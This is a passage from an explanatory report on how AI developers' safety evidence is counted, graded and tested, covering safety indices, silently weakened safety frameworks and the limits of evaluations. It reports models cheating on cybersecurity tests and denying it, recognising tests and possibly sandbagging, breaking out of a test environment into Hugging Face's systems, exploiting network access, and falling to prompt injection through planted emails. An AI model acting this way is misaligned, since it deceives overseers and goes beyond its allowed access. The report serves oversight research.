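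The choice of subjects also strongly affects which companies score well. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR and AISI because these cover subjects like biosecurity. A developer that spent its whole testing budget on weapons and hacking would score close to zero. Anthropic averages 0.51, below OpenAI (0.74), DeepSeek (0.77), Meta (1.18) and Google (1.30), even though it has more safety results than any of them in Stanford HAI's table. It scores zero for both environmental costs and moderation labour.

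### Reading a hundred model cards

Because well-known companies are not typical of AI developers, Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They sorted the contents into 11 categories and marked each card's coverage of each category as detailed, mentioned only or absent.

More than 90% of the cards covered evaluation metrics, which mostly measure how well a model performs, and about 65% covered safety evaluation. The ratio of the first share to the second is roughly 1.4, compared with 7.2 from Stanford HAI's tables.

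The 1.4 compares how often developers mention capabilities and safety. A card counts as covering safety if it has a single sentence on the subject, and Mamirov and colleagues found that the safety sections were often superficial. Stanford HAI's rule would not count that sentence. The low ratio is therefore not evidence that small developers are more careful than OpenAI or Google, and it shouldn't appear on the same chart as a ratio that compares results.

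They also scored 50 models automatically. For each item on a checklist, their software searched the web, and three language models then voted on whether the documentation was detailed, superficial or absent. The checklist assigns 45 of its 100 points to critical risks and safety evaluations. The largest loss was on tests of deception, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points (four per model), or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58% of those for child safety.

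The whole exercise cost less than $3, so anyone could easily repeat it every month to maintain a series of safety counts.

Such a series would still need human checks. Three language models can all make the same mistake, and a document is marked "absent" both when it doesn't exist and when the web search fails to find it. The 50 models also include vision systems, for which a test of deception may make no sense. The paper is also inconsistent about the length of the checklist, which has 23 items in the text and 36 in the table. xAI ranks near the top with about 80%, although Stanford HAI's tables have no results for its Grok 4.1.

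### What counts as a release

The largest of the four counts covers Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Reuters reported the findings. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%) and found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that could be matched to a specific model.

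SemiAnalysis defined safety results by subject instead of by benchmark. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis accepted specific results for a named model on harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It excluded general claims that the developer had trained or tested a model for safety. Because it accepted in-house tests, a narrow choice of benchmarks can't explain the low share.

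The choice of models matters much more here. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the 857 consist of 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a flagship with a full set of safety tests and nine smaller versions with none, its share is 10% if every version counts and 100% if only the flagship does.

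The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how far the rule could change the overall figure. If the 857 releases belonged to families of five on average, there would be about 171 families. If each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, 18% of families would have a published result, five times the published share, and more than four in five would still have none. The 18% is a maximum for families of that size, and the actual share is probably lower because some of the results probably belong to the same family.

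One argument for the strict rule is that a smaller model may refuse harmful requests less reliably than the flagship, so the flagship's results don't show that the smaller model is safe. But counting every version gives a minor update the same weight as a model with millions of users. Publishing one share for all releases and another for each company's most capable models would let readers see how much the rule matters.

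Companies also name and divide their versions differently, and Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis warned against turning the shares into a safety ranking for that reason. The 3.6% doesn't show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones, since the report had no comparable figures for the United States. It also isn't a capability-to-safety ratio, which would require a count of capability results for the same 857 releases. A single share for almost six years can't show a trend, though SemiAnalysis recorded release dates and could calculate a share for each year.

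Some relevant evidence falls outside the count. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. But most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so nobody can match them to a model. Colville found that Chinese companies' technical papers describe some misbehaviour by AI agents, including exploiting network access that their test environments allowed and crashing internal systems. An analyst who looks only for test results might miss these incidents.

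Third parties sometimes publish safety results that a developer has not. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that Z.ai had reported no results on agent security for GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran its own tests, in which attackers hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to make the model carry out a malicious task. A count of all published evidence should include CAISI's results, but a count of developers' disclosures should not.

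### Late and missing results

Only nine of the 31 results that SemiAnalysis matched were available at or before launch, equivalent to 1.1% of all releases. The other 22 are still useful to researchers, but they came too late to help anyone outside the company judge the model before its release. The delay matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download, because the developer can't recall the copies if a later test reveals a danger.

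American companies have been late as well. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said it would not publish one because the model was not at the frontier. A count should record Google's card as late and OpenAI's as not published.

OpenAI's reason has some merit, since a model weaker than its predecessors may add little risk. But it lets the developer decide which models are worth reporting on. An analyst who excludes every model its developer calls "not frontier" will find better coverage than one who fixed the list of models in advance.

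A fair count of late safety results also has to give every model the same amount of time. Developers had more than 20 months to publish a safety result for a model released in January 2025 before SemiAnalysis stopped counting, but only two weeks for one released on 1 September 2026. Recent models will therefore look worse even if companies' habits haven't changed. The remedy is to report the share of models with a safety result at launch, after 30 days and after 90 days, and to leave out of each figure any model that hasn't been out that long.

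Publishing safety results late can change the ratio as much as the choice of tests does. If developers publish their capability scores on launch day, the ratio for the Chinese releases would be 3.4 times (31/9) as high when it includes only the safety results available that day as when it also includes the late ones.

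## Grading companies' safety practices and disclosure

A count of published results doesn't measure the quality of the tests. Reuel and colleagues' scores from 0 to 3 measured how much detail a developer gave, but a company can describe a useless test in great detail. Graders try to judge quality directly, so someone has to decide what good practice looks like and how much each part matters.

Suppose one company tests its models very well but has no policy to protect employees who report safety problems, while another has an excellent policy but tests almost nothing. A grader who gives testing 80% of the marks will rank the first company higher, while one who gives it 20% will rank the second higher, even though both graders read the same documents.

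### Panels and rubrics

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on a panel of experts to decide how to weigh the evidence. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

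| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
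| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The "existential safety" grade measures how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+. The panel found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

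The overall grade is a poor measure of safety evidence because it also covers matters such as watermarks, military contracts and whistleblowing. The risk-assessment domain is a much closer measure. Its six indicators cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to bring those capabilities out, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, independent reviews, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws. No company had run a trial with human participants on the flagship model the institute assessed. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it indicated that the testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use.

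Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, fixed the weights in advance instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance each make up a quarter of the total.

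Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, while Cohere scored lowest with 8% and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the rubric describes an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, so companies could score much higher by copying one another.

One criterion covers proof that a company's safeguards against misuse are sufficient. For full marks, the company must justify in its framework, in advance, that the planned safeguards will meet the required standard. The rubric's example is a company that uses experiments to show how much refusal training it needs to resist 99.9% of jailbreaks. The framework must also state beforehand what would count as sufficient proof and why, and leave as little as possible to the company's discretion. A company that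 only has a process for gathering such evidence gets partial credit. Six companies scored 25% on this criterion, three scored 10% and three scored 0%.

This is about as close as the rubric comes to requiring safety evidence, but when the weights are multiplied out, it makes up only 1.75% of the total score. If Anthropic published complete proof, its score would rise from 34% to about 35.3%. A management risk committee that meets regularly is worth nearly as much, at 1.56%. The scores for individual criteria, which Stelling and colleagues publish in full, are therefore more useful than the total for judging whether safety evidence is keeping pace.

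The panel and the rubric disagree about some companies. The panel rated Google DeepMind well above Meta, while the rubric gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta's framework makes firmer commitments than Google DeepMind's, but the panel also considered research, model cards and conduct. Both ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but this agreement is weaker confirmation because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence.

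Stanford researchers' Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on whether they disclose information. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators about how a company builds a model, what the model is like and how people use it. Each "yes" earns one point, so describing the training data counts as much as reporting a test for dangerous capabilities. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

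### Comparing one edition with the next

The editions differ in ways that affect these averages, which suggest that companies became more open and then less so. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators but collected information differently. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information on ten developers. In 2024, they asked fourteen developers to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. The average rose 21 points partly because companies were asked to disclose more, but readers still gained access to the new information.

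The fall from 58 to 40 doesn't measure how much any company cut back on disclosure, because the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, changed both the indicators and the set of companies. It added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. These replaced older indicators, since the total stayed at 100. The edition also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies average 58 and three newcomers average 20, the overall average falls to 49, even if no company discloses less than before. Some decline probably did happen, because Reuel and colleagues found that Meta, Google and Anthropic each gave less detail over time. Measuring it would require comparing the scores of companies that appear in both editions, using only the indicators that both editions share.

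The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has changed less. The institute has published it four times since November 2024, when it covered six companies. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, the institute kept 35 indicators, added two, brought one new expert onto the panel and began grading Mistral. Mistral's inclusion alone lowered the average company score from 1.39 to 1.27.

Comparing a single company's grades over time avoids that problem, but small changes still mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the C+ cut-off of 2.3. If all seven experts grade a domain and one of them grades it a full letter higher, the overall score rises by 0.024, which would have been enough to keep the C+. The report also gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard but a C+ in its text.

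DeepSeek's fall from D to F is more robust. A D requires at least 1.0 points and DeepSeek now scores 0.47, so it lost at least 0.53. Both new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are in the "current harms" domain. To cause the whole fall, they would have had to lower DeepSeek's grade in that domain from nearly an A to its present D-, which is hard to believe. xAI's fall is less clear. It required a loss of only 0.35 points, and the panel gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to generate sexual images of children. For the first time since the index began, xAI also failed to return the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about it.

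SaferAI's framework scores also allow only narrow comparisons over time. Its first assessment, in 2024, covered everything a company published, including system cards, so its totals can't be compared with later ones. But xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the later study, so Stelling and colleagues could score both versions by the same rules. Some scores fell. For example, Google DeepMind's earlier version listed the kinds of evidence the company would use to monitor a model after release, such as attempted misuse and continued testing, while the new one said only "post-market monitoring".

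### When a company rewrites its own standard

If a company deletes a promise to have outsiders attack its safeguards before each release, an auditor who compares its conduct with the current text will find nothing wrong. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, but xAI had removed that commitment by August. xAI had also set specific capability thresholds in a draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, its Grok 4 model, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final version in August no longer contained them.

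*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often companies make such changes without telling readers. It compares twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies and traces each commitment in the old text to its counterpart in the new one. A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the company (as when "may" replaces "will"), what the company will disclose or what happens as a result. Rewording a commitment without changing its force does not count.

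Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes:

- For 140 of them (36%), a reader of the account would learn what had changed and in which direction.
- For 134 (34%), the account named the commitment or its general area but not the direction or substance of the change.
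- For 118 (30%), it gave no indication of the change at all.

Companies left 64% of material changes at least partly unexplained. OpenAI, for instance, had promised to keep enabling external research and government access to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the difference in any of the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The company dropped that figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Meta was more candid about a large change, stating in its changelog that the measure for models above its high-risk threshold had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

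The 64% depends on how the changes are counted, because a company that mentions a whole group of commitments in one line may leave several changes unexplained. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document and counted a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the figure fell to 49%.

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share drops to 70% without the changes that both weakened and strengthened a commitment, which Zhu classed as weakenings. Companies also added 173 new commitments, which are not part of the 306. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the share of weakenings to 48%. These counts don't show whether the additions make up for the losses, because a new promise to publish a summary counts as much as a lost promise to stop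 training.

Zhu also reports that companies are quieter about weakenings, leaving 70% of them at least partly unexplained, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This finding is less certain because it depends on the line between a full and a partial announcement, where the coders disagreed most. If only changes left out of the account entirely count as silent, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The coders were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded the changes independently.

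Anthropic's revision of February 2026 was the largest in the study, with 86 material changes. It removed the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic explained that decision at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite the explanation as an example of more transparent revision. Yet by Zhu's count, the company's account left 58 of the 86 changes at least partly unexplained and did not cover 27 of those at all. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for several other revisions, but not for this one.

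Anthropic's overall grade in the AI Safety Index stayed at C+ after this revision. One expert on the panel wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave Anthropic a B- for its framework, the best grade in that domain. The B- is defensible because the framework was still more detailed than its rivals' frameworks. But a reader who follows only the grades would see no change in a year when the leading company withdrew one of its most important promises. Graders could make such changes visible by naming the version they assessed and listing the commitments that had changed since the previous edition.

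### Objections to the grades

Critics can fairly say that graders reward documents more than results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to write these commitments down because outsiders can't hold them to private intentions. This argument supports using the rubric to test accountability, but it doesn't make a high score evidence that a model is safe.

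The AI Safety Index partly answers the objection by also grading outcomes, including results on safety benchmarks and a company's record of incidents. But these outcomes make up one of six domains, and a company with few users will tend to have fewer incidents however careless it is. The Future of Life Institute also concedes that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. An F in risk assessment may mean that the company ran no tests or that it published none. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding which model to trust, but less for a capability-to-safety evidence ratio, which leaves out unpublished tests anyway.

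Another objection is that the institute campaigns on AI risk and so has an interest in low grades. Critics can point to its indicators, which give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a public statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute responds that the grades are awarded by seven experts, whom it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But the institute also chose the indicators and assembled the evidence, and some of the experts are campaigners themselves. David Krueger, one of the seven, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

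The two contested indicators probably have little effect on the main results. If all the indicators in a domain had equal weight, each of these would contribute at most 0.07 points to the overall score, so together they couldn't close the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. They could change the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart; of the two, only Z.ai answered the survey. Outsiders can't calculate the exact effect because the experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

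SaferAI has a different conflict of interest, because it helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework and then ranked that framework third of the twelve, with a score of 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can regrade G42 and check whether it still ranks third.

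## Judging what a safety test still shows as models improve

A developer gets the same credit in a count, and usually in a grade, for running a test on this year's model as for running it on last year's, but the two results can differ greatly as evidence. If a model with limited abilities fails at a dangerous task, evaluators can reasonably conclude that it doesn't know how to do it. If a much more capable model fails, they should ask how long it tried, what tools it had and whether it was really trying.

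### Why a failed attempt proves little

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat test results as *lower bounds* on capability. A model can do at least the dangerous tasks it completed in a test, and perhaps much more, since it may have failed at others only because of the test conditions.

The gap between the lower bound and a model's true capability depends on *elicitation*, testers' efforts to get the model to show the most it can do. On one hacking benchmark that Barnett and Thiergart cite, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

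The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4 Turbo. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test. Outsiders usually can't tell how much capability a developer's testers have missed. Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) that developers were underestimating their models in this way and sharing too little for anyone else to judge by how much.

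To test for misuse, testers need to find more of what a model can do than an attacker would, but not everything. They can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state's experts. The risk from a model acting on its own is harder to test for, because the model might use abilities that no tester had brought out.

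### What a reassuring result is worth

A failed attempt is still reassuring if a dangerous model would probably have succeeded. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the available test clears 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the test would clear 760 of the 800 safe ones and 20 of the 200 dangerous ones. Clearing the test would therefore lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 20 in 780, or about 2.6%.

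Now suppose that models have learned to recognise the test, so it misses half of the dangerous ones. It clears 100 dangerous models along with the same 760 safe ones, so a cleared model has an 11.6% chance of being dangerous. The developer has still run one test and published one clean result, so the count of safety evidence hasn't changed.

In general, if p is the chance of danger before the test, m is the share of dangerous models that the test misses and c is the share of safe models that it clears, the chance of danger after a clean result is:

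pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)

A stronger model may also be more likely to be dangerous in the first place, which raises p:

| Chance of danger before the test | After a clean result, if the test misses 10% | After a clean result, if the test misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 34.5% |

If the chance of danger is 50% before testing, even the good test leaves a 9.5% chance. The evidence is as strong as it was for the earlier model, but it may no longer be enough.

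Running more tests helps only if they miss different models, and a count of test results doesn't show whether they do. If four tests each independently miss half of the dangerous models, clean results on all four reduce the chance of danger from 20% to 1.9%, which is better than the single good test. But if models recognize all four tests by the same clue, a dangerous model that gets past the first will also get past the others, and the chance of danger stays at roughly 11.6%.

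Nobody knows these percentages for real frontier models, because measuring a miss rate requires models known to be dangerous. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, applies the same reasoning to tests for *misalignment*, goals that conflict with what the developer intended. A clean result should lower the estimated risk only if the tests reliably catch misaligned models. They won't if a model can evade detection, or if training has made its misbehaviour harder to see without removing it.

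### Tests that models have outgrown

Saturation also makes a test useless. As models improve, even safe ones score high on tests for dangerous capabilities, so a high score does little to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If the test in the example flagged 98% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, a flagged model would have a 21% chance of being dangerous, up from the analyst's initial estimate of 20%.

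By February 2026, Anthropic considered all of its current cybersecurity tests saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the Cybench hacking exercises when it had 30 attempts at each. It scored 66% on another test, CyberGym, with one attempt per task. That leaves room for a better model to score higher, but it is far too high to support a claim that the model lacks the skill.

Anthropic's benchmarks could also no longer rule out that its model had reached the next capability threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cut-off scores Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic instead relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model could do the whole job with current or near-future scaffolding, though some thought sufficiently powerful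 scaffolding might bring it close. The employees' judgment is probably a better guide to the job than any benchmark. But impressions from 16 people who work for the developer are weak evidence, and outsiders can't reproduce them as they could rerun a benchmark.

Near-saturated tests also misled people outside the company. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the hacking skills of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and that this hid a large gap between the models. Some other comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5.

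### The end of inability arguments

In January 2025, Transformer published Buck Shlegeris's prediction that inability arguments would fail within a year. Biology tests were already becoming weaker evidence of inability. Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its section on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

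The prediction was largely right for biological weapons. In 2025, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and OpenAI began treating some models as "High".

Epoch AI examined the biology tests behind such decisions and concluded that they were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests could show only a limited amount. For example, they arguably missed the physical difficulties of the work. Epoch AI still judged Anthropic's precaution largely justified. That is sensible, because an uninformative test does not change the original estimate of the risk, and a 20% chance that a model could enable amateurs to develop such weapons would be far too high. For the same reason, an analyst should not record a precautionary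 classification as a finding that the model is dangerous.

Developers still make some inability arguments. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections and argued that the model fell short of the next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It acknowledged "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about this, partly because it has a limited understanding of potential attackers and the capabilities they would need.

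### Models that recognise the test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could raise the miss rate as in the worked example. Developers can measure it only roughly. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of AI companies using models for safety work. In AISI's tests without step-by-step reasoning, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned in 12.7% of cases that it might be in a test, compared with 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

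Opus 4.5 mentioned its suspicions less often, but it may not have had fewer of them. When AISI asked the models to tell its tests from ordinary use, Opus 4.5 was slightly more accurate in some settings. AISI found some evidence that Opus 4.5 was not inclined to sabotage research, but warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

Anthropic also acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

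METR (2026) raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR still agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". When a reviewer accepts a conclusion but doubts one of the tests behind it, the conclusion depends more heavily on the other evidence.

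Later in 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It cited incidents involving its models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests, which were designed to measure hacking skill rather than alignment.

Anthropic then simulated one of these incidents, which had involved Claude Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Whenever either model took a harmful action, it had first stated that its environment was simulated. The models might behave better on a real network, in which case the simulation overstates the danger. But a model that mistook a real network for a simulation could do real harm, and the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

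Questioning a model after a safety test doesn't reliably reveal whether it cheated. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models later, they often failed to admit it.

### Tests that stop after one question

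A test can also lose value because people start using models differently. Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for improving such tests. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

Someone who wants harmful information can work up to it gradually. According to Business Standard, Anthropic gives the example of a user who presents a romance scam as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

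Suppose a model responds properly to 98% of messages in a test that sends each one in a separate conversation. If its mistakes are independent, it will make at least one in 9.6% of five-message conversations and in 33% of twenty-message ones. The developer would report a 2% failure rate in either case. A determined user would probably cause mistakes more often than these figures suggest, because he can adapt each message to the last answer.

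Refusal rates can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a refusal test but offers no support to a person in crisis. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as compliance with harmful requests.

Models that use tools or work with other models are even harder to test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford University explained that each step from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the results.

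### Less time for outside testers

Outside testers could catch some of what developers miss if they had enough time. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that their testing periods have shrunk from about five weeks to sometimes as few as five days. His account fits the public record for at least one model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

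Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build scaffolding suited to the model or rerun tests that went wrong. These testers have to rely on public benchmarks and existing prompts, which models are also most likely to have saturated or to recognise.

Limits on the number of test runs weaken the results further. If a model misbehaves in none of n runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour in such runs is below about 3/n. If a developer allows 60 runs a day, the tester can put the rate below about 1% after five days without misbehaviour, and below about 0.25% after 20 days. Suppose users then give the model a million similar tasks. If the model behaves the same way outside tests, the five-day result rules out more than about 10,000 cases of misbehaviour, and the 20-day result rules out more than about 2,500.

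What a safety test can show also depends on the type of access testers have. With *black-box* access, they see only a model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* access also lets them inspect and change its internal workings, and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such access uncovered dangerous capabilities that ordinary prompting had missed. White-box access also gives testers more opportunity to leak company secrets, though controlled interfaces can reduce that risk.

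Developers usually give testers access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers have to "stay on their good side," and he blamed this dependence for short testing periods and limited access. The dependence could also discourage testers from publishing unwelcome results, though Chan did not say it had.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outsiders to start testing models during training, since a capable misaligned model could do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to a hacking challenge. One of those models was still unreleased, so even a generous testing period just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

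### An inability argument under outside review

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances.
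2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument. They challenged its first premise by citing accidents that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error.

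The CrowdStrike example is convincing because it shows that ordinary checks can let through a disastrous change that nobody tried to hide, and a misaligned model might need only one such change. The Knight Capital example is less convincing because the loss was well below Barrett and colleagues' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

They found the evidence for the second premise moderately strong as long as the claim was narrow. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but this was only weak evidence that it would lack them in actual use. Several of the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. DeepMind also had not made clear whether the claim covered the model alone or with tools and long-term memory, which might make it more capable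 than the version tested.

Other important information was missing from the case:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm".
- It limited the case to "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- It did not explain which future observations would make the argument invalid.

The last omission is serious because the safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve some of them. Situational awareness, for example, makes an AI product more useful. A safety case like this one needs an expiry date, or at least a list of results that would invalidate it.

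Barrett and colleagues applied the standard they would expect for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had written it only as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's own bias. They had limited contact with the company, and some of the missing information may exist in private. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for making a more explicit argument than most public justifications for releasing a model. Outsiders can find the argument's weaknesses partly because DeepMind published so much detail.

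### Whether better tests can restore the value

Barnett and Thiergart consider some of these limits fundamental. They think that testers who rely on observing a model's behaviour can't establish an upper bound on its capabilities, however much they test. They are right if the bound has to be certain, but a company deciding whether to release a model can use uncertain evidence. In the worked example, reducing the miss rate from 50% to 10% cuts the remaining chance of danger from 11.6% to 2.6%. The practical question is whether better tests can achieve reductions like that.

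Biology provides some of the best evidence that harder tests help. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on Anthropic's biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful and led to slightly more critical errors. The trial therefore revealed a weakness that the tasks had not revealed. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want trials like this to become standard for measuring *uplift*, the additional harm that a person could do with a model compared with conventional tools. A trial gives only a lower bound on uplift, because other people might get more out of the same model.

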